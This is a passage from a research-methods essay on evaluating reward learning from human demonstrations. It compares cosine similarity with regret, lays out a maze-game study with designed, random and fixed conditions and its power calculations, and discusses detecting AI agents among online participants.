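### Similar weights, different behaviour

When researchers have a true reward, whether induced or stated, they can compare it with the learned reward directly. Many methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features. A common score is then the cosine similarity between the true weights w and the learned weights w′, which is often called alignment:

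cos(w, w′) = (w · w′) / (‖w‖ ‖w′‖)

The cosine similarity between the learned and true reward weights is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A related score is the average squared difference between the weights. Regret instead depends on the behaviour that the learned reward produces.

These scores can give very different results. Suppose a person's weights are 1 for the value of a prize and −0.3 for each square of gravel, and the learner infers 1 and −0.1. The cosine similarity between the two sets of weights is 0.98, an angle of only 11 degrees. In one maze, a path to a prize worth 1 crosses two squares of gravel, while a paved path leads to a prize worth 0.7. With the inferred weights, the gravel path is worth 0.8 and the paved path 0.7, so the learner chooses the gravel path. Its true value is 0.4, so the learner loses 0.3 of the 0.7 available,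 or 43%.

The table compares this learner with two others in three mazes. In each maze, a prize worth 1 lies beyond a stretch of gravel, and a less valuable one is at the end of a paved path.

| Learned weight for gravel (true weight −0.3) | Cosine similarity | Regret: 2 gravel squares, other prize 0.7 | Regret: 4 gravel squares, other prize 0.7 | Regret: 1 gravel square, other prize 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
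| −0.1 | 0.98 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.88 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The learner with the lowest cosine similarity has the lowest average regret, so cosine similarity is not a reliable measure of success. Performance in a single maze isn't reliable either. Judged only on the third maze, a learner that ignores gravel completely would seem perfect, although it does very badly in the second.

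Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that both problems can be arbitrarily bad. If the cosine similarity is below 1, however close, there is no limit on how much reward the learner might lose. In the first maze, for instance, multiplying all the features by 10 would multiply the loss by 10 without changing the cosine similarity. A learner can also earn nearly all the available reward in a training environment and almost none in some test environment.

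The best path can change abruptly as the weights change. In one example, a robot goes around an obstacle on the same side for a wide range of weights, then switches to the other side once the weight on path length is high enough. A small error near the switch therefore matters much more than a large error elsewhere, which may have no effect.

To see how often this happens outside constructed cases, they drew random pairs of true and estimated weights for a mobile robot, a simulated car and an arm that serves drinks. The average correlation between cosine similarity and the share of available reward was only 0.41 to 0.45 in the three tasks. Reward in one environment also correlated weakly with reward in another for the mobile robot (0.44) and the car (0.48), but more strongly for the arm (0.80). They didn't run any reward-learning algorithm, and many of the random estimates were far from the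 true weights, so the correlations could be different for a good learner's estimates.

User studies also report such scores. Tung and colleagues used the correlation between true and learned rewards over a grid of feature values, which is essentially a cosine similarity that gives more weight to features with a wide range. When real people answered the questions for the navigation task, their method reached a median correlation of 0.78, compared with 0.57 for questions built from random paths in random environments. In simulation, the random questions had done at least as well as their method on this task. The researchers say people found the random paths harder to interpret, so simulation may have understated the benefit of the designed method. But the correlations don't show how much better the robot's routes became.

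The choice of score may also have affected the conclusions of the table-laying study. Each participant took turns teaching a robot with a simulated co-teacher whose lessons they couldn't see. Mirenzi and Admoni compared two conditions in which the robot showed the participant something it had already learned, either its average belief or whatever would best correct the participant's picture of what it knew. The corrective version led to significantly higher alignment (p = 0.018) but did not reduce regret significantly more (p = 0.476). However, the alignment score reflected everything the robot had learned by the end, including from the co-teacher, while the regret score counted only the participants' own turns. The two results might therefore have differed even if both had used the same score.

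### Measures for a test of environment design

A human test of environment design should mainly measure regret in environments the learner has not seen, calculated from an induced reward. The method is supposed to produce rewards that work in new environments, and neither similar weights nor good behaviour in the training mazes shows that it has. Researchers can calculate the same score for simulated demonstrators in the same mazes to measure how much of the simulated gain remains with people.

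The researchers should choose the test environments before the experiment and use the same ones for designed and random training environments. A random sample gives a fair average, but some environments will be so easy that almost any reward does well. Wilde and Alonso-Mora suggest also selecting test environments actively or adversarially, which might limit how badly a learned reward could do elsewhere. In the gravel example, this would mean including mazes near the point where the better path changes. Reporting the random sample's average separately from the worst result in the selected mazes would keep the hard cases from distorting it.

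Ellis and colleagues warn that a policy can score badly because its training failed, even if the learned reward is good. In small mazes, researchers can avoid this problem by calculating the best policy exactly. The error in each weight is still worth reporting because it can show, for example, that the learner consistently underestimates how much the demonstrator dislikes gravel.

Held-out choices can help check whether a participant pursued the induced reward. If the learned reward predicts the participant's later choices better than the payments do, the participant was probably pursuing something else or making the same mistake repeatedly. High regret would then be weaker evidence that the learner had misjudged that person's goal. Ellis and colleagues recommend judging a reward on comparisons that represent the setting where the robot will use it, so the held-out choices should include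 environments like those in the final test.

A separate part of the study should let participants pursue their own preferences, because an induced reward can't test those. Participants could then compare two behaviours in new environments, one learned from designed environments and the other from random ones, and choose between them without knowing which is which. A direct choice is more informative than a satisfaction rating, because someone who sees only the path across the gravel may not realise that there was a paved one.

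## What would an adequate study with real participants look like?

Researchers have put people in designed environments, run learners live and given participants a known reward. No study appears to have combined all three with people demonstrating a task, then compared the gain from designing the environment with the gain in a matching simulation. A maze game with about 36 participants would be enough for a first attempt.

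### Six conditions and two gains

In the game, a participant walks through mazes that contain several kinds of prize and patches of gravel. The researchers pay a set amount for each prize and deduct a set amount for each square of gravel, so they know which reward the learner should infer. Every participant gives eight demonstrations in each of three conditions:

- In the designed condition, the learner chooses each maze after seeing the earlier demonstrations.
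- In the random condition, a program draws each maze from the same collection.
- In the fixed condition, the participant walks through one maze eight times.

Simulated demonstrators go through the same conditions as the real participants, with the same payments, set of mazes and number of demonstrations. The learner starts each condition from the same prior. The researchers then calculate the learner's regret in test mazes it has not seen. The table shows invented results, with regret as a share of the available reward.

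| Demonstrator | Fixed maze | Random mazes | Designed mazes | Gain from design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Human | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.10 |

The main result is the human gain from design, which is the regret with random mazes minus the regret with designed ones. Here it is 0.10, half the simulated gain. The researchers should also report all six averages, because the gain can shrink for different reasons. In this example, replacing the program with people raises regret by 0.20 in designed mazes but only 0.10 in random ones. The gain would also halve if people did unusually well in random mazes, but that would not count against the design method.

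Using one collection of mazes keeps the comparison fair. If the random mazes came from a cruder generator, some might have no route to any prize, and the learner would seem to choose well just by avoiding them. The fixed maze should also come from the collection, and it should differ for each participant so that the result doesn't depend on a single layout.

An optional fourth condition would test whether the learner needs to adapt its mazes to each person. Participants would walk through mazes that the learner had designed for someone else. If those mazes worked equally well, researchers could prepare a good set in advance.

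### Running the learner during the session

Studies of active learning sometimes let the learner select from answers that people have already given. That would be impractical here because the learner's choice of second maze depends on what the person did in the first. With 500 mazes in the collection, each participant would have to record a demonstration in every one to ensure that the learner's choice was covered.

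The learner therefore has to work while the participant waits. *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, 2023) lists delay, fatigue, distraction, misunderstanding and disagreement between people among the things that synthetic feedback leaves out. The delay it refers to is in people's answers, but a slow learner also causes trouble, as the participants who waited 45 seconds for each comparison question made clear.

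In small mazes, the researchers can do most of the computation beforehand. With 1,000 candidate rewards and 500 mazes, they would solve 500,000 short planning problems and store the results. After each demonstration, the learner would only update the candidates' probabilities and look up the expected regret in each maze. Any remaining wait should be the same length in every condition, because otherwise participants would have more time to rest or get bored in the designed condition.

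### What participants have to know

Suppose a participant takes the long paved route although the short one earns more reward. Before calling this a bias, the researchers have to show that the participant could have worked out which route was better. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) makes this a general requirement. Participants must know what they can do, what might happen and how the researchers will score their choices, in enough detail for a perfectly rational person to identify the best choice.

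They judge a choice by the information available at the time. Someone who takes an umbrella because rain is likely has chosen well even if the day stays dry. Likewise, a participant in a slippery maze who takes a sensible risk and loses has not made a mistake.

Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of people making decisions with help from AI. The requirement applied to 39 of them, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only ten of the 39 gave participants enough information in at least one condition. In many of the others, participants had to guess part of the problem, so an apparent bias might have been a reasonable guess that differed from the researchers'.

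For the maze game, the instructions should state the payments, the chance of slipping and when a walk ends, and the screen should show the whole layout. Many reward-learning algorithms also assume that the demonstrator discounts future rewards by a fixed factor, but a person has no reason to do so if the payment is the same however long the walk takes. Researchers can provide a reason by ending walks at random. If the walk has a 5% chance of ending after each move, future payments lose value at the same rate as with a discount factor of 0.95.

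With this information, the researchers can ask where a mistake came from. Hullman and colleagues distinguish between failing to take in what a display shows, holding wrong beliefs about the odds, and choosing poorly given one's beliefs. After a few mazes, participants could mark every opening they see and estimate how often they will slip. Someone who marks the opening but still takes the long route has a different problem from someone who never saw it. These questions should come at the end of a condition, because asking about openings will make people look for them.

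The main comparison would still be valid if the instructions were incomplete. If the researchers assign the order of conditions at random and designed mazes lead to lower regret, the designed mazes caused the improvement. But the researchers couldn't attribute the remaining regret to human bias.

### Practice and payment

Participants should start with a few practice mazes that include every feature of the game, followed by a short test of the rules. The test might ask what reward a route across two squares of gravel earns. It should not ask people to find the best route, because that would exclude the people whose mistakes the study is about. Anyone who fails should leave before the first condition begins, so that exclusions can't differ between conditions.

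Kaufmann and colleagues warn that introductory examples can strongly influence later behaviour. If every practice maze has a hidden opening, people will search for openings from then on. Randomly drawn practice mazes are safer, and researchers can also use demonstrations in them to fit a model of each person's behaviour.

It is less clear how much bonus payments help. Kaufmann and colleagues cite several studies in which performance bonuses did not improve label quality, and others in which higher pay led people to do more work but not better work. Here, though, a bonus also defines what participants are trying to do. Hullman and colleagues recommend using the same scoring rule to pay participants and to judge their decisions, but found that only 7 of the 39 studies had clearly done this. If researchers pay a flat fee and then calculate regret from a table of prizes and gravel, some participants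 will ignore the prizes and gravel and go straight to the exit.

The difference in pay between routes also needs to be large enough for participants to notice. A rule for selecting revealing mazes may favor those in which two routes pay almost the same, and participants have little reason to think hard about a difference of half a cent. Hullman and colleagues advise simulating an ideal participant beforehand to check both statistical power and fair pay. In this study, the simulation would show how much participants would lose by choosing carelessly in each condition, and whether designed mazes, which often block the nearest prize, lead to smaller bonuses. If they do, the researchers can raise the base payment for everyone.

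### Order, fatigue and expertise

People will improve during the session and then get tired, so the order of the three conditions should vary between participants. Kaufmann and colleagues found no study that had measured fatigue in this kind of research, though survey researchers have found that it seriously alters later answers. Each condition should also have its own payment table, so that participants aren't just repeating what they learned. The conditions can come in six orders and so can the tables, which gives 36 combined schedules, one for each participant.

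Balancing the order spreads practice and fatigue evenly across conditions, but it can't remove every influence of one condition on the next. People who do the designed mazes first might learn to look for openings. Their demonstrations in random mazes would then be more useful, and the gain from design would look smaller. The researchers can check for this by comparing the conditions using only the first one each person did. That leaves 12 people per condition, enough to detect a very large influence but not a moderate one.

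The participants should resemble the people who will use the method. Kaufmann and colleagues report that many papers omit who gave the feedback, and that participants in the others have ranged from the researchers themselves to contractors and students with no background in machine learning. The choice can matter a great deal. In an experiment they cite, researchers and paid workers agreed in 38% of cases when judging sentiment and 46% when judging summaries. But the researchers agreed with one another only 60% of the time on a small subset of the tasks, so lack of expertise can't explain all the disagreement.

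For a household robot, the natural choice is people who have never heard of reward learning. A study could also recruit experts, but detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between the two groups' average gains would take about 64 people in each group.

### Time, effort and failed attempts

Eight demonstrations can demand more of participants in one condition than in another. Kaufmann and colleagues make this point about labels, arguing that researchers should measure people's time as well as count their answers. If a designed maze takes 40 seconds and a random one takes 20, eight designed mazes take as long as 16 random ones. If the researchers saved the learner's estimate after every demonstration, they could also compare regret after equal numbers of minutes. Participants could briefly rate their mental effort after each condition to show differences that aren't reflected in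 the time taken.

The researchers should decide in advance how to treat failed attempts, such as when a participant runs out of time or leaves through an empty exit. Every attempt should count as one of the eight, with no retries unless the software breaks down, because a robot in someone's home would not detect that an attempt had failed. If failures are more common in designed mazes, discarding them would also make the design method look better than it is.

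Many other choices could bias the result, including the learner's prior, the test mazes and the grounds for excluding a participant. In *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, Collins (2025) recalls that experimental psychologists once relied on small samples, unavailable data and analyses flexible enough to give a hypothesis several chances to be supported. Preregistration, or publishing the plan before collecting data, limits this flexibility. The plan should name the comparison between designed and random mazes as the main test and include the learner's final code.

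Afterwards, the researchers should, with participants' consent, release every maze, every move with its timestamp, and the learner's beliefs at each step. Other researchers could then apply their own inference methods to the same behaviour. The demonstrations in random mazes would be the most reusable, because no particular learner's beliefs influenced which mazes people saw.

### Misread demonstrations or badly chosen mazes?

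If the gain with people is disappointing, the learner may have misinterpreted good demonstrations or chosen mazes in which people revealed little. Barlas and colleagues distinguish robustness in inference from robustness in design. They classify Tang and colleagues' selection rule as robust only in design and their own method as robust in both, so a learner can have one problem without the other.

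The researchers can separate the two by analysing the same demonstrations twice. The first analysis uses the model of behaviour that the learner assumed during the session. The second uses a model fitted to people's behaviour in the practice mazes, where the reward was also known. The fitted model could have a measured β or allow for people who miss the same opening every time. The table shows the regret that might result in two invented cases.

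| | Designed mazes, assumed model | Designed mazes, fitted model | Random mazes, assumed model | Random mazes, fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread demonstrations | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Badly chosen mazes | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

In the top row, the demonstrations in designed mazes contained plenty of information about the reward, and the fitted model recovers it. In the bottom row, even the fitted model learns less from designed mazes than from random ones, so the designed mazes were probably a poor choice. The evidence for that conclusion would be weaker if the fitted model predicted people's moves poorly in the designed mazes, because it might also be inferring the wrong reward from those moves.

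Tang and colleagues show why choosing better data can't fully make up for a wrong model. They divide a learner's squared prediction error into three parts. Suppose the correct value in a test case is 10. The best overall version of the learner's model predicts 8, but the learner has settled on a version that predicts 7. The squared error is 9, of which 4 comes from the limits of the model, 1 from the learner's distance from the best version, and 4 from both errors being in the same direction. If the learner had settled on a version that predicts 9, the errors would partly cancel and the total would be 1.

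The choice of data affects the last two parts but not the part that comes from the model's limits. This calculation applies to predictions rather than regret, but it gives a reason to expect that some of the loss with people will remain until the model improves.

Reanalysing the data can't fully show what better modelling could achieve, because the learner picked the designed mazes using its assumed model and might have picked others using the fitted one. To find out, the researchers would have to run another live condition in which the learner uses the fitted model from the start.

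### How many participants?

Each participant's gain from design is their regret with random mazes minus their regret with designed ones. Suppose these gains average 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.20. The effect is then half a standard deviation (d = 0.5). If the gains follow a bell curve, about 69% of people do better with designed mazes.

The researchers want an 80% chance (the power) of detecting this effect with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of participants is approximately

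n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² + 1.96² / 2

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. The last term corrects for having to estimate the standard deviation from the data. With d = 0.5, the formula gives 31.4 + 1.9 = 33.3, so the study needs 34 people. The 36 schedules described above therefore leave room for two dropouts.

| Average gain, in standard deviations | Participants needed |
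|---|---|
| 0.2 | 199 |
| 0.3 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 34 |
| 0.8 | 15 |
| 1.0 | 10 |
| 1.3 | 7 |

With seven participants, as in the human test of β-fitting described earlier, a study can reliably detect only effects of about 1.3 standard deviations or more. For the average gain to be that large, about 90% of people would have to benefit. Kaufmann and colleagues found that the studies they surveyed generally had fewer than 20 people giving feedback. Studies of that size will miss many worthwhile gains and will tend to overestimate those they detect.

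The researchers want to know about people in general, so they should count participants rather than demonstrations. Seven participants who each give eight demonstrations in random mazes and eight in designed ones supply 112 demonstrations, but the researchers have still observed only seven people. If two of them habitually miss openings, more demonstrations will only show the same two people missing more openings.

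Collecting more data from each person reduces the number of participants needed, but only up to a point. Suppose that people's true gains have a standard deviation of 0.12, and that chance in a single comparison adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.16. Together these give the standard deviation of 0.20 used above (0.12² + 0.16² = 0.20²). If every participant did the whole comparison four times, averaging the results would halve the noise, and the study would need 19 people instead of 34. With unlimited repetitions it would still need 14. Even four repetitions would make the session very long.

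Thirty-four people are enough to detect a gain but not to measure it precisely. With an observed gain of 0.10, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.03 to 0.17. If the simulated gain was 0.20, the gain with real people could be anywhere from 15% to 85% of that. Narrowing the interval to 0.03 on either side would take about 170 people. A study of 36 that finds no significant difference between the human and simulated gains has therefore not shown that they are equal.

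### Are the participants people?

Recruiting online makes larger samples affordable, but some submissions may come from software or from people copying a chatbot's answers. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) stress that these are separate problems. They also distinguish an agent that completes a survey when given a link from one that maintains a false identity on a recruitment platform, which is much harder.

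The best evidence on how often participants use chatbots to complete studies comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers on Prolific, a recruitment platform, with the workers' 712,930 submissions. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on at least one study, but it contributed to only 1% of submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The workers were all regular ChatGPT users, which may have raised the estimate, but the study did not count use of other chatbots.

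Other findings are less reassuring for a maze study. Assistance was more common in longer and better-paid studies. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's detector for AI-written text does not screen. Researchers approved 99.6% of assisted submissions for payment, so workers have little financial reason to stop.

Estimates of the share of participants that are fully automated conflict. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and detected agents in 11% to 16% of responses from Mechanical Turk and at most 1% elsewhere. Differences in quality between human respondents on different kinds of platform were a bigger problem than agents. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*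 (Chen, Urminsky and colleagues, 2026) found that between 6% and 41% of participants failed its tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person.

The tests differ, and neither result is conclusive. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific funded the study with the lower figures and supplied its detector, which outside researchers can't examine. The higher figures may include many real people, because a careless person online might fail a test that an attentive person in a laboratory would pass.

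A maze game is harder to automate than a questionnaire, but not impossible. *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested four inexpensive AI models on ten behavioural experiments in a web browser. Only 167 of 400 sessions passed every check for completion. In a foraging task, people stay longer in one place when the next is harder to reach, but none of the 32 AI sessions that could have shown this pattern did. A more advanced model did better in a single run of each experiment, so these failures may not last.

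Contamination by capable agents would make the human results look more like the simulation, because an agent that plans good routes behaves much like a simulated demonstrator. Suppose the true gain is 0.10 for people and 0.20 for agents. If 1% of participants were agents, the average gain would rise only to 0.101, and a sample of 36 would probably contain no agents. If 16% were agents, the sample would contain about six, and the average gain would be 0.116.

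The agents in *CogArena* took up to about 12 times as long as people to respond, which Fernandez and colleagues suggest could help researchers spot them. But slowness alone is poor evidence of an agent. Chetverikov (2026), in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, argued that unusual response times do not imply bots, and *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* (2026) accepts this about its authors' earlier data. Excluding slow participants could also bias the comparison, because people may need longer to study a designed maze.

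No single safeguard is likely to be enough. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, tested nine AI agents on a survey and found no check that reliably caught them all. They recommend that platforms verify identity more strictly and that researchers use several kinds of check, especially on written answers. A maze study could ask participants to explain one of their routes in a sentence or two. *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour* (2026), an experiment with an economic game, used a comprehension test and disabled copying and pasting, but acknowledges that these measures can't stop someone from consulting a chatbot on another device.

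*What is the 100% Human Guarantee?* says that Prolific offers refunds for AI agents its checks identify, but only in studies built with certain tools. Researchers who run a live learner on their own server would have to find out whether the checks work there. Whatever checks they use, they should state their exclusion rules beforehand and report the results with and without the flagged participants.

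A sample of 36 is small enough that researchers can invite people to a laboratory, which avoids most of these difficulties. Kaufmann and colleagues note that misunderstandings are also easier to correct in person. But the participants will often be students from one university, so an online sample is more useful later, to test whether the result extends to other people.

### Four stages

The study should come third in a series of four. At each stage, the researchers can make a stronger claim if the results are good, or stop before spending more of people's time.

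| Stage | Demonstrators | Claim that a good result permits |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Programs with varied noise and biases | The gain survives the mistakes that the researchers programmed |
| Pilot | About ten people | The procedure works and participants understand it |
| Confirmatory study | 36 or more new people | Design reduces regret for people like these in this task |
| Replication | New people and a second task | The gain is not peculiar to one game or group |

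The researchers first test the method on the varied simulated people described earlier, so that they can fix its weaknesses before recruiting anyone. They should also publish the simulated gain for each type of simulated person as predictions before the confirmatory study. The human result might match one type much better than the others, although several types could have the same predicted average gain.

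The pilot is meant to show how long the mazes take, which instructions confuse people and whether the software works. It can't establish how large the effect is. Even the standard deviation will be uncertain, since an estimate of 0.20 from ten people is compatible with true values from 0.14 to 0.37. Detecting an average gain of 0.10 could therefore take anywhere from fewer than 20 people to around 110. A cautious researcher would plan for a standard deviation near the upper end of that range, or choose the smallest gain that would justify the extra computing and recruit enough people to detect it. Pilot participants should not count towards the confirmatory sample, because the researchers will have changed the procedure after watching them.

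If the confirmatory study finds a gain, the finding applies only to a reward that the researchers assigned. The part recommended in the previous section, in which participants pursue their own preferences, would support a claim about satisfaction with the learned behaviour but not about regret. If the study finds no significant gain, the confidence interval shows which gains remain plausible. An interval from −0.02 to 0.03 would rule out a useful improvement in this game, while one from −0.10 to 0.15 would be inconclusive.

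The replication should change the task itself, not only its images. In a driving task, for example, people have to steer continuously, and their mistakes come from clumsy control as well as poor planning. If possible, a different research group should run the replication, with the same learner and a new preregistered plan. Recruiting online at this stage would bring in a wider range of people, but if the gain disappeared, the researchers would not know whether the change in task or the change in participants was responsible. Repeating the maze game with part of the online sample would help them find out.
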